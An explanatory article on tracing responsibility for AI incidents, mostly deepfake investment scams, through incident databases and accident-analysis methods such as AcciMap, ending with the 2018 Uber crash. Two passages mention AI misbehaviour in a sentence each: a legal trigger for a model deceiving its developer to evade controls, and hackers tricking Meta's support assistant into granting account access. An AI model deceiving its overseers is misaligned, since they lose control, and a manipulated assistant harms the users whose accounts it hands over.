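# Systemic accident analysis of AI incidents in which upstream parties are unidentified

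## How an AI harm passes through several parties, and why some stay unidentified

Systemic accident analysis is a branch of safety engineering that explains an accident by the whole system of organisations, people, rules and equipment around it, not only by the person or part that failed last. Two of its methods are AcciMap, which maps contributing factors by level of society, and CAST, which looks for inadequate control. Engineers developed such methods for industries like aviation, rail and chemical processing, where an investigator can usually find out who built the equipment and who ran it. Investigators often can't identify these parties when a harm involves artificial intelligence. For example, a pensioner may lose savings to a fake video of a celebrity, and nobody learns who made the video, what software they used or whose model the software ran on.

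Such an event is generally called an AI incident, but definitions differ. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue, includes any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events in which harm has happened, and calls those that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) discusses these definitions alongside the legal ones, which are narrower. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" must lead to one of a short list of outcomes, including death and serious harm to property (European Commission, *Article 3*, wording of May 2026). California's law on frontier models has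 even narrower triggers, although one of them, a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, requires no harm. An AI-enabled fraud that empties someone's savings account is an incident under the AIID and OECD definitions, but whether it is a "serious incident" under the EU definition depends on how serious the loss is.

### From a base model to a loss

In a common kind of fraud, a social media advertisement appears to show a well-known person recommending an investment. The person never recommended it, and someone generated the face, the voice or both.

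The first party is the supplier of a base model, a general system for producing speech, images or video. The supplier decides what goes into the training data, what requests the model should refuse, and whether customers must use the model through the supplier's servers or may download its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. This last choice greatly affects later tracing, because a supplier can monitor use on its own servers. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen requests and outputs as they happen, followed by slower reviews of the logs. Once people have downloaded the weights, the supplier sees at most a download count.

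Somebody else may then adapt the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a small set of examples, such as photographs of one actor. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computation this takes by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 80% of the model variants tagged by their creators as depicting an identifiable person, or 27,549, were made with LoRA. One user had uploaded 975 deepfake variants, and almost 2,400 new ones appeared in December 2024. The study concerns intimate images, so these figures don't measure fraud, but they suggest how many strangers can be involved between a model company and a finished fake. The uploader picks the subject and the training pictures but normally never sees what other people make with the variant.

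The tool maker turns a model into something an untrained person can use, such as a tool that makes a video from an uploaded photograph and a typed script. This party decides who may open an account, whether users must prove that the person depicted has agreed, and how long to keep logs. The maker of an online service sees the uploads and the results, but the maker of a program that runs on the buyer's own computer sees only the sale. AIID editors call this party the developer, while EU law uses the term provider, meaning roughly whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The tool maker may know little about the model it has built on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why risks stay hidden from parties further down the supply chain. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial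 confidentiality. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when several firms' components are used together.

The deployer is the party that puts the tool to use, lawfully or not. In this example, it is the fraud operation. The deployer chooses whom to impersonate, writes the pitch, opens the advertising account and builds the web page that takes the money, and so sees more of the chain than anyone else. The deployer is seldom one person. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam text messages, describes "scam farms" whose workers, often coerced or trafficked, depend on message writers, infrastructure suppliers and money launderers. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) examines fraud on Dread, an underground forum, and divides the trade into six stages, from developing a capability to extracting value from it. A small group of users who connect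 the stages accounts for most of the output. A single entry for "the deployer" can therefore cover many parties across the fraud trade.

The advertisement reaches its audience through a platform, whose managers decide which advertisers to accept and how closely to check them. The platform company sees the account, the payment, the clip and the clicks, but usually not what happens after the viewer leaves for another site. A European Commission press release of 3 December, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), describes this stage on Facebook and Instagram. Commission officials found millions of deceptive advertisements, shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-made or altered footage of public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. Clicking on one typically led to a fraudulent page that might ask for payment details. The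 Commission also considers that Meta failed to put in place measures to detect the fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it.

The viewer is the last party, who sees a face, a web page and somewhere to send money, and decides whether to click and whether to pay. Payment often involves cryptocurrency, which featured in 72% of investment frauds, according to a summary of the FBI's figures by ASIS, an association of security professionals. For 2025, the FBI's complaint centre logged 22,364 complaints with an AI element and losses of $893 million, out of a total of more than a million complaints and nearly $20.9 billion in losses, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press account of the annual report. The true AI share is probably larger, because victims may not know that AI played any part, and a complaint enters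 that count only if the victim recognised the AI.

Parties earlier in this sequence are upstream of those later in it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI-related activities, and draws these relationships as a graph with an arrow from each supplier to its recipients. The same party can be both upstream and downstream, as the tool maker is downstream of the model supplier and upstream of the fraudster. Where supply runs in a circle, as when users' data goes back into training, no party is clearly upstream or downstream. The definition needs some widening for fraud, because it covers only organisations, whereas an adapter may be a lone hobbyist, and because the company hosting a scam page supplies no AI. In the wider sense, an upstream party is anyone whose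 earlier decision or product made the harmful use possible. One party can also hold several positions. For example, a fraud ring that fine-tunes a downloaded model for itself is adapter, tool maker and deployer.

No party sees the whole chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of each party's view its "accountability horizon". System prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a language model before any user types, are a small example. Each firm in a chain can add its own, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only the prompts it added.

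### Five reasons why a party is missing

The party in one of these positions can be missing from the public record of an incident for quite different reasons, and the reason affects how much further investigation would help.

Some parties conceal their identities. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* describes scammers who rent phone numbers, use disposable SIM cards and shared hosting, and switch numbers and web addresses once a filter catches them. An investigator who can demand records from hosts, telephone companies and payment firms can sometimes identify them, but someone working from press articles almost never can. Even good records may lead to a stolen identity, or to a coerced worker instead of the organiser. Delay makes identification harder because companies delete old logs.

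In other cases a bank's fraud team, a platform's billing department or a detective with an open case may know the party's name but not have published it. Reporting laws can also leave names unpublished. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that authorities receiving serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act have no mandate to share them publicly, and that the Californian and New York laws contain no public disclosure requirement. This gap is in principle the easiest to close, because the information exists and releasing it requires only permission or a court order.

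Some reports give a category instead of a name, such as "scammers", "criminals" or "an overseas gang". The Commission's release on Meta, for example, names the platform company but calls the people behind the advertisements only scammers. This is reasonable in a document about millions of advertisements, but it leaves a database editor nothing more exact to enter. Whether investigation would help depends on why the name is missing. The journalist or official may have left it out for legal reasons or may never have had it, so it is worth asking them before recording the party as unknown.

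A product may also contain an undisclosed component. For example, a website may name the tool maker but not the supplier of the underlying model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that AI supply chains often come with little documentation of what depends on what. Cen and colleagues found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 public documents, but warn that such documents omit private deals. Their search started from 36 large model suppliers and best covers the firms connected to them, so it could easily miss a small face-swapping service. If investigators can reach the tool maker, they can identify the supplier by asking directly, making a legal demand or running technical tests on the product. If the tool maker has vanished too, they are much less likely to succeed.

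Finally, a party may be unidentified because nobody looked for it. A reporter writes about the victim and the sum lost, and has no reason to ask which program made the video. This gap is the easiest to close if the advertisement or web page still exists when somebody tries. Until someone looks, nobody can tell whether another reason also applies, such as a party hiding its identity.

Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to whoever compiles a record from facts that have become unattainable, for instance because a system never logged its inputs or somebody destroyed the logs. An unpublished name is unavailable, but a fraudster's concealed identity may be either, and which one it is can depend on how soon somebody asks. Paeth and colleagues expect some information to be missing even when reporting is compulsory.

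### Two different questions about one incident

For any incident, one can ask who made the tool, who deployed it, and who was harmed. Incident databases record the answers as names, with a field for each party. These names help people who want to hold someone responsible or count how often a company's products are involved in harmful events. If nobody can supply a name, that part of the answer is missing, and further reasoning about the incident will not reveal it.

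An analyst can also ask why the whole arrangement allowed the harm, including why an advertiser with a false identity could buy space and why an earlier victim's report did not stop the next advertisement. The answers are decisions, conditions and the links between them, and some hold whoever the fraudster was. If a platform accepted an advertiser without checking its identity, that is a finding about the platform even if no one ever traces the advertiser. An unidentified party still leaves gaps in the explanation. Without access to a tool maker's staff or documents, an analyst cannot say why it left out a consent check, or whether it considered one. The main uncertainty in applying systemic methods to these incidents is how much they can explain despite such gaps.

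### Why the record consists mostly of news

No public body has the general task of investigating AI incidents, so the catalogues draw on what others have already published. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AIID, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most submissions were news articles, and most contributors who described their habits sent in stories they happened to come across. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news platform. It has 9,218 incidents, compared with the AIID's 1,460, but it works in four-day windows and can split one event into several when coverage is spread out.

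According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm must pass six filters to get into either collection. It must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it must exist and survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. A harm is filtered out at the recognition stage if the victim never suspects that the video was synthetic, and at a later stage if the victim does suspect but is too embarrassed to tell anyone.

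In aviation, by contrast, investigators mostly know who was involved in an accident by the time they ask why it happened. In the United States, federal law makes the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, responsible for investigating civil aircraft accidents. Its investigators may enter the site, examine the wreckage, inspect company records and subpoena witnesses and documents. Airlines must notify the board of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. Investigators can also trace the aircraft to an owner through its registration mark.

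Reporting duties for AI cover much less. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific duties only in the EU, where they apply to high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, and in California and New York, where they apply to a handful of frontier developers. A face-swapping app would probably fall outside all of them. Reporting duties work when the party is identifiable and has something to lose. US regulators have required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes since 2021, so Mengesha and colleagues could take their counts for 2024 and 2025 (537 and 1,021) directly from the official data. They could not establish a trend for deepfake scams, because "attackers declare nothing" and failed attempts go unreported.

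Legal powers over the other parties in a fraud exist, at least in Europe. The Commission's officials relied partly on Meta's replies to formal requests for information, but the officials were asking how the company manages the risk across millions of advertisements, not who placed a particular one.

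## How incident databases record who was involved

An attribution schema is the set of fields an incident database uses to record the parties involved, usually one for each role, such as the maker or user of an AI system. Databases define these roles differently, and their editors differ in what they enter when a name is missing, which affects what researchers can find and count.

### The four fields of the AI Incident Database

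An entry in the AIID consists of one or more source documents and the editors' short summary of the event. Editors also attach labels to each incident in four fields. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define them as follows:

- The developer is whoever built, trained, supplied or materially produced the AI technology.
- The deployer is whoever selected, operated, implemented, authorised or intentionally used the system in practice.
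- The harmed or nearly harmed party is the person, group, institution, property interest or social system that suffered the harm or narrowly escaped it.
- The implicated systems are the products, models, platforms or workflows that played a part.

The full names of the first three fields include "alleged" because the editors record what sources report and don't rule on every claim.

The developer field can include both the company that supplied a base model and the tool maker that built a product on it. If an editor enters both, the field does not show which is which. The deployer field also includes both the people who authorised a use and those who carried it out.

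A scam in Guernsey, listed on the AI Incident Database's *Unknown generative AI tools* page, is typical of entries that name few parties. In August 2025, scammers allegedly used a deepfake video, fabricated images and fake local news articles to make it appear that the island's chief minister, Lindsay de Sausmarez, was endorsing a fake investment scheme. The developer field lists "Generative AI developers", "Deepfake technology developers", "Voice cloning technology developers" and "Image generation technology developers". The deployers are "Scammers" and "Scammers impersonating Lindsay de Sausmarez". The only party named is de Sausmarez, who is listed as harmed alongside the public and "Epistemic integrity", roughly people's ability to know what is true. The four developer labels could refer to four companies, to one company whose product has all these functions, or to a hobbyist who adapted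 a downloaded model.

### Labels for parties that nobody has named

When a party is unidentified, editors of the AI Incident Database have usually labelled it by combining a technology or activity with a plural noun, often with "unknown" in front. The database's *Unknown AI developers* page, for example, lists an incident about an allegedly AI-manipulated video of a Moldovan minister. In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor now tell editors not to create "unknown" labels. Editors should instead enter a class that the sources support, such as "scammers" or "chatbot developers", and should name no specific entity if even the role is uncertain. Atherton and McGregor also warn editors not to infer that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google made a tool because of how its output looks or how widely the company's products are used.

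The guide makes replacing the old generic labels a high priority, and editors have evidently replaced some of them. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfake creators* page, for instance, still has "unknown deepfake creators" in its web address. Anyone who measures how often developers are unidentified by searching for the word "unknown" will get a lower figure as editors replace the labels, even if nobody has identified any developers. Atherton and McGregor caution that merging and renaming labels can change totals without any new incident, and advise researchers to record the date they took their data.

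Several labels on one incident can also inflate a count. One AIID incident concerns a network of investment scams that reportedly spread across 15,500 web domains and used Keitaro, a traffic-tracking tool, to hide its pages. It has seven deployer labels:

- "FaiKast"
- "Quantum AI"
- "Quantum AI scammers"
- "Scammers"
- "Unknown AI-themed investment scammers"
- "Unknown cryptocurrency scammers"
- "Unknown operators of malicious Keitaro infrastructure"

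Some of these clearly overlap, and "Quantum AI" is also among the implicated systems. Counting every pairing of an incident with a deployer gives seven for this event and counting incidents gives one, but neither number is an estimate of how many gangs there were.

The opposite problem arises when one label covers unrelated parties. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfake technology developers* page includes a 2023 incident in which someone made fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school. The Guernsey scam has the same label, though there is no reason to think that the same company made both tools. A reader could learn from a high total for this label that deepfakes are common in the database, but could learn little about any company. Very specific labels make repeat offenders hard to find. For an incident involving fake audio of the Philippine president, the database lists both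 "Unknown actors" and "Unknown actors targeting Ferdinand Marcos Jr." If the same people later imitated another president, an editor following this pattern would probably create another label for them.

Editors can also put a label in the wrong field. For example, the AI Incident Database lists "Unknown AI developers" as a deployer in two incidents. One concerns a US soldier accused of generating sexual images of children. The record lists the soldier as the developer and the unknown AI developers as the deployer, so the two appear to be reversed. In a third incident, about scammers imitating small businesses, the developer field lists both "Unknown AI developers" and OpenAI. That could be correct if the scammers used several tools, but the incident will appear both in searches for unknown developers and in searches for OpenAI.

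A missing name also makes it harder to connect incidents. The AIID calls a separate event a variant if it involves the same AI system, similar causes and similar harms. When the system in either event is unknown, Atherton and McGregor recommend the looser link "related incident". Two frauds committed with the same face-swapping tool will therefore probably not count as variants until someone identifies the tool.

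The developer is unknown in "almost a half" of reported incidents, according to *Alleged Developers*, an undated page of an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify AIID incidents. This is the most recent figure the initiative has put in writing. The same page gives OpenAI's share as 14% and Meta's as 10%, but only among incidents whose developer was one of the ten most frequently reported. The current tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, whose text gives no share for unknown developers. The share may have grown, because the tool maker is often unidentified in deepfake incidents. In the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems for generating video, voices or images account for around half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022.

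The tracker also has a field called "entity", but it records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, so readers can't use it to find a company.

### An older CSET field, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC

An early schema on the AI Incident Database (AIID) site, developed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, had a field for responsibility. The site's *CSETv0* page gives the schema's definitions and its results for 100 incidents. The "System developer" field recorded the entity that created the AI system. "Party responsible for AI system" listed up to three parties that had operational control over the system, "or control over those who did". In organised fraud, that last phrase would cover the head of a scam operation who never uses the software but directs the workers who do.

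CSET's analysts rarely encountered such cases. They classed 72 of the 100 incidents as accidents and only 4 as deliberate or expected, with the rest unclear. They most often held Google, Amazon, Tesla, Facebook and Apple responsible, companies whose involvement is usually easy to establish. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, by contrast, reports in the current tracker that about half of incidents were intentional and that the AI system's most common purpose was to generate deepfake video.

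The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AIM publishes a short explanation of why each article describes an incident or a hazard. The OECD's *Narayana Murthy Targeted by Deepfake Endorsement Scam Using AI-Generated Content* (2023) covers a cluster of articles about fake videos in which Murthy, a founder of the Indian software company Infosys, seemed to endorse trading apps. The explanation for one article lists deepfake video and synthetic voice software as the AI systems, and the spread of misinformation as harm that has already happened. This is enough to classify the event as an incident, although the explanation does not name the software's maker or users.

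The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* also proposes a common format for national authorities and others to report incidents. It lists the AIID, AIM and the OECD's product recall portal among its four main sources. A recall normally starts from a product with a known maker, which a deepfake scam usually lacks.

The third large collection is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), to which members of the public contribute cases. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examines 202 of its privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024. It sorts them into 13 types across four stages of an AI system's life, and records their causes, the entities responsible and who disclosed each incident. The responsible entities include AI algorithms and malicious people as well as developers, governments and organisations that adopt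 AI. This category combines a party's role with whether it was to blame. The AIID keeps the two separate, so a company can be listed there as the developer without anybody having judged it responsible. The study also found that developers and the organisations using AI disclosed few incidents themselves, so the parties most likely to know what system was involved seldom supplied the record.

### The DISC codebook and its rule on quotations

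For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) needed a more exact schema to match incidents to companies. They investigated whether companies had warned investors about a type of AI harm before their own systems caused it. For this they built the Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus (DISC), which combines incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They told their coders to work from the articles rather than copy the databases' developer and deployer fields, which follow different definitions.

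DISC has three positions for parties. The deployer is the party whose use of the AI system, under its own authority, led to the harm. The provider, a term DISC takes from the EU AI Act, is roughly the tool maker. The upstream provider supplied the component that failed or through which the harm came about. DISC therefore records a tool maker and its model supplier separately, whereas the AIID would list both in its developer field.

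Each position also has a status. A party is "named" if the articles name it or single it out, and "described" if they refer to a specific party without naming it, such as "a US regional bank". The status is "unknown" if the articles give only a category, such as "scammers", or nothing at all. Deployers have an additional status for personal use, which covers an individual making a revenge deepfake but not someone running a scam for money.

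Coders must support every label with a word-for-word quotation from the record or its articles. If they can't find one, they must enter "unknown" and may not rely on general knowledge. In 2018, for example, a machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon is the named deployer. A coder might guess that Amazon also built the machine, but the provider is recorded as "unknown" because the articles don't identify the maker.

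To record the upstream provider, the coder first describes the component and then looks for its supplier. In a deepfake fraud, the entry could be a voice-cloning model whose supplier is unknown. This is better than an empty field because it records that the component existed and that somebody must have supplied it.

The "unknown" status still discards some information. The AIID keeps "scammers" as a searchable label, which indicates what kind of people were involved. DISC gives deployers whom the articles call scammers the same status as deployers the articles don't mention. The status also doesn't show why a name is missing. It covers concealed identities, names that the police have withheld and cases where no reporter asked who was involved.

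The two schemas can also assign roles differently when the facts are undisputed. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the AIID lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. In DISC, Meta is both provider and deployer, and a hacker who exploits someone else's system is not a deployer. DISC has a separate misuse field where a coder can record that a third party was responsible.

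### When a platform counts as a party

These definitions are hard to apply to deepfake fraud, because the advertisement usually reaches the victim through a platform that didn't make it. Under the DISC rules, the deployer is whoever made the content, not an account or page that only publishes it. However, an organisation is also a deployer if it runs an AI system on other people, and the codebook's examples include a platform that ranks or moderates content. Most large platforms both carry and rank advertisements, so a coder has to decide which AI system the harm came through.

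The AIID guide makes a similar distinction in its section on influence operations. A platform that carried the material counts as an implicated system, but it counts as a deployer only if it operated or materially implemented the relevant AI. The table applies both sets of rules to one fraudulent video.

| What the platform did | AIID | DISC |
|---|---|---|
| Carried a video that a fraudster made elsewhere | Implicated system | No position |
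| Used its own AI to choose who saw the video, and an article links this to the harm | Deployer, and developer if it built the AI | Deployer, and provider if it built the AI |
| Supplied the generator that the fraudster used | Developer | Provider, with the fraudster as deployer |
| Ran AI moderation that missed the video | Deployer, if the editor treats moderation as part of the incident | Deployer, if the coder treats moderation as the system behind the harm |
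| Never checked the advertiser's identity | Implicated system at most | No position |

The difference between the first two rows depends largely on what the reporter wrote. If an article says only that the video "appeared on Facebook", a DISC coder has no quotation showing that Meta's ranking system played a part and should leave Meta out. The coder can record Meta as the deployer if the article adds that the platform's algorithm showed the video to pensioners, even though the platform may have behaved the same way in both cases.

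The last two rows mean that a platform whose AI moderation fails may receive a position in the record, while one that doesn't screen its advertisements at all receives none. This is because the definitions start from an AI system and cover those who made or used it. That suits DISC, which concerns companies' disclosures about their AI, but it is less suitable for finding out why the fraud succeeded.

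The DISC coders seem to have recorded platforms as providers or deployers fairly readily. Allmendinger and colleagues mention deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook among the frauds they matched to company filings. An incident could be matched only if an SEC-registered company was its provider or deployer, so Meta was presumably recorded as one or the other in some of the cases. The coders may have counted its advertising or ranking system, but the paper doesn't explain this.

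### What the DISC figures show about missing parties

After merging duplicates, Allmendinger and colleagues had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, 6,129 of them from AIM. They classed 3,828 incidents (43%) as the work of malicious actors or other misuse. In 1,706 of these (45%), the coders found no named AI actor, meaning no named provider or deployer. This count excludes incidents where the articles name only one of the two, so the number of misuse incidents with at least one unidentified party is almost certainly higher.

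Studies that begin with company names will therefore miss many frauds. To compare an incident with investor disclosures, the researchers needed an SEC-registered company with filings both before and after it. Only 1,901 incidents qualified. In this subset, the share of misuse fell from 43% to 8%, while that of safety failures and technical limitations rose from 13% to 30%. Missing names explain only part of this change, since many named parties are private companies or have no SEC filings for other reasons.

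Two language models did the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a fixed 10% sample. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Over three runs, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.66 would mean that the coders agreed on 83% of cases. Kappa may be lower for deployers because that field requires harder judgements, such as whether a platform merely carried something or whether a person's use was private.

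Agreement between two models from the same company is limited evidence that the labels are correct, because the models may make the same mistakes. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison on 100 incidents, where a human coder and Opus 5.5 reached a kappa of 0.92. But this figure covers all the labels together, so it doesn't establish how accurate the deployer labels are. The labels also can't include anything the articles leave out, however accurate the coding is.

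Allmendinger and colleagues left upstream providers out of their main analysis, then included them in a separate test. This added 53 matched incidents to the 1,901, mostly through Alphabet (11), Meta (10), Amazon (7) and Nvidia (6). The small increase doesn't show that upstream suppliers are rarely involved. The 53 exclude incidents already matched through another company, and the researchers couldn't test another 23 links because the necessary filings were missing or uncoded. Private suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't file with the SEC. Most importantly, a supplier can be counted only if an article identifies it, which is least likely when the tool maker is also unknown.

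### What the fields can and cannot hold

Attribution schemas work well for finding and comparing incidents. AIID editors pair a specific name with a broader class where the sources support both, so a researcher can look up one company or every incident involving voice cloning. When no name is available, the class label still helps police in one country find similar scams elsewhere. DISC records makers and users of AI in separate positions, which allows comparisons that a single "company involved" field would not. Companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents in which they provided the system, but in only 24% of those in which they deployed it without providing it.

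Incident counts can mislead because entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) vary widely in scale. A network that used 15,500 domains is one incident, and so is the case of a woman in Guelph, Ontario, who reportedly lost $14,000 to a fake video of the YouTube star MrBeast. Atherton and McGregor warn that a company's total may reflect the size of its product range or past tagging habits and doesn't measure culpability.

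The databases mostly don't record how the parties are related. The AIID's page for each entity lists others that appear in the same incidents, but according to the guide, this doesn't establish ownership, partnership or control. Editors can also record an explicit relationship between two entities, but such records are much less common. DISC's positions imply an order from supplier to user, but the parties are in separate lists. If an incident has two tool makers and two deployers, the lists don't show which deployer used which tool.

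Researchers can try to infer the missing links. In *Exploration of Entity Identification and Graph-based Relationship Curation*, Muzaffar, Thirumal Reddy and Bazargun (2025) grouped AIID labels by similar wording and drew a graph with links from developers to deployers and from both to victims. Such a graph can help people explore a large database, but it can also make unverified links look established. In the Guernsey scam, linking each of the four developer labels to each of the two deployer labels would produce eight links, without a source for any of them.

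Omissions are harder still to record, because the fields are for parties that built, supplied or used an AI system. DISC coders must leave out a party that the articles name but don't show acting in one of the positions. Neither schema has a field for a regulator that had the power to stop a type of advertisement but didn't use it, unless the regulator also deployed AI or suffered harm. The AIID does record what regulators do in response to an incident, after the harm has occurred. DISC includes "governance failure" among its risk types, but coders choose only one type per incident, and for a deepfake scam that will normally be fraud. Other schemas classify causes, which helps with a different part of the problem.

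A party that prevents a loss may go unrecorded. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a bank employee who steps in when a victim is about to send money after a call with a cloned voice. The event qualifies as near harm because the employee intervened, but none of the four fields can record the employee or the bank in that role. The fields also cannot record a bank as a contributor if it lets the same payment through.

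## AcciMap and the Actor Map, shown on the 2018 Uber collision

An AcciMap is a diagram with one row for each level of society, from government at the top to equipment at the bottom. The analyst fills the rows with the decisions, actions and conditions that contributed to an accident and joins them with arrows. The diagram can include parties that incident databases leave out, such as a regulator that failed to act. A companion diagram, the Actor Map, places the parties themselves at those levels.

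### Safety as a problem of control

The method comes from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. His group first designed control and safety systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led them to study plant operators, work planners, managers and finally the law. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) concluded that safety means keeping a hazardous process under control, and that every level of society plays a part in this. Legislators weigh safety against other goals, such as employment. Regulators and industry associations turn laws into rules, companies adapt the rules to their own work, and managers and staff apply them. Information about what actually happens should travel back up through work logs, incident reports and accident analyses.

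Several pressures weaken this control. Technology changes faster than management, and law changes more slowly than either. Managers push for lower costs because their companies compete, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Rasmussen argues that these pressures gradually move work towards the limit of what is safe. People may not notice, because the loss of one safeguard usually has no visible effect in a system with several.

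One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people in charge of the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable each made decisions that suited their own department, and none of them could easily see how those decisions combined. He thought that preventing the final mistake in such a case would probably only postpone the accident, because something else would set it off later.

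The AcciMap in his paper concerns a tanker truck that ran off the road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. The lower rows include snowfall, a narrow path and another truck blocking the road. The higher rows include transport schedules, the road maintenance budget, regulations for tank design and national transport policy. The labels are generic and name no person or firm, although the analysts presumably knew who was involved.

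### How to draw an AcciMap

Analysts have since written down the procedure in several versions. Branford, Hopkins and Naikar, in *Guidelines for AcciMap analysis* (2009), arrange causes by how remote they are from the outcome. HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, an undated guide from a human-performance group in the oil and gas industry, starts with the immediate causes and works upwards. Others list the parties first. The steps are broadly as follows:

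1. Fix the outcome, meaning the harm to explain.
2. List the parties at each level. This produces the Actor Map.
3. Place the factors, by asking what each party did, or failed to do, that affected the outcome.
4. Draw an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly brought about.
5. Test each arrow.
6. Derive recommendations from the factors that somebody could change, control or compensate for.

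HPOG sets two conditions for an arrow from A to B. First, B would probably not have occurred without A. Second, B must be a direct result of A, with no other factor needed in between. For example, an arrow from a long shift to a crash might meet the first condition but fail the second, because the driver's loss of attention comes between them. The analyst then adds the loss of attention to the diagram. The first condition always takes judgement to apply because it concerns something that didn't happen. Two careful analysts may disagree about whether B would probably have occurred without A.

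This test doesn't determine where the analyst should stop, since every cause has causes of its own. HPOG's rule is to follow each chain as far as possible, at least to the level of the organisation, while including only the factors a reader needs to understand the events. The rule sets a minimum depth but no clear end point, so one analyst may stop at a company's training budget while another goes on to the market conditions that reduced it.

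HPOG also tells analysts to fill any gaps so that every chain is unbroken. Investigators who can question staff and read company records can look for more evidence, but the instruction encourages analysts without that access to guess. The guide's long list of typical causes, such as cost cutting and inadequate supervision, is useful for thinking of questions, but copying one into a gap adds no evidence.

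HPOG says that factors at the organisational level and above should not focus on particular individuals, so an analyst would write "inadequate pilot training" without naming the pilot. But every recommendation must identify the party responsible for making the change.

### The collision in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

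The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), 20 months later. The report reconstructs the last seconds from data that Uber supplied. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The system first classified her as a vehicle and then as an unknown object. It switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle for a while. After each change, the software stopped using its record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

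With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that Herzberg was in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator received no warning during that second. When it ended, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The design allowed harder braking only if this could prevent the collision altogether, and by then it couldn't. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

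The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the Arizona transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

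### Two chains from the roadside upwards

Before the final report came out, Stanton drew an Actor Map and an AcciMap of the crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), written for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues also published the work as a journal paper with the same main title.

The Actor Map has eight levels, because it adds national committees and international influences above the usual six. It contains 19 "actors", of which six are objects or places: the car, the bicycle, the road, the junction, the signs and the median, the strip between the two carriageways. The other 13 are:

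- the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which write technical standards
- the US federal government
- the state governments and regulators of California and Arizona
- the urban planners
- Uber, Uber's engineers and Volvo
- the driver and the pedestrian

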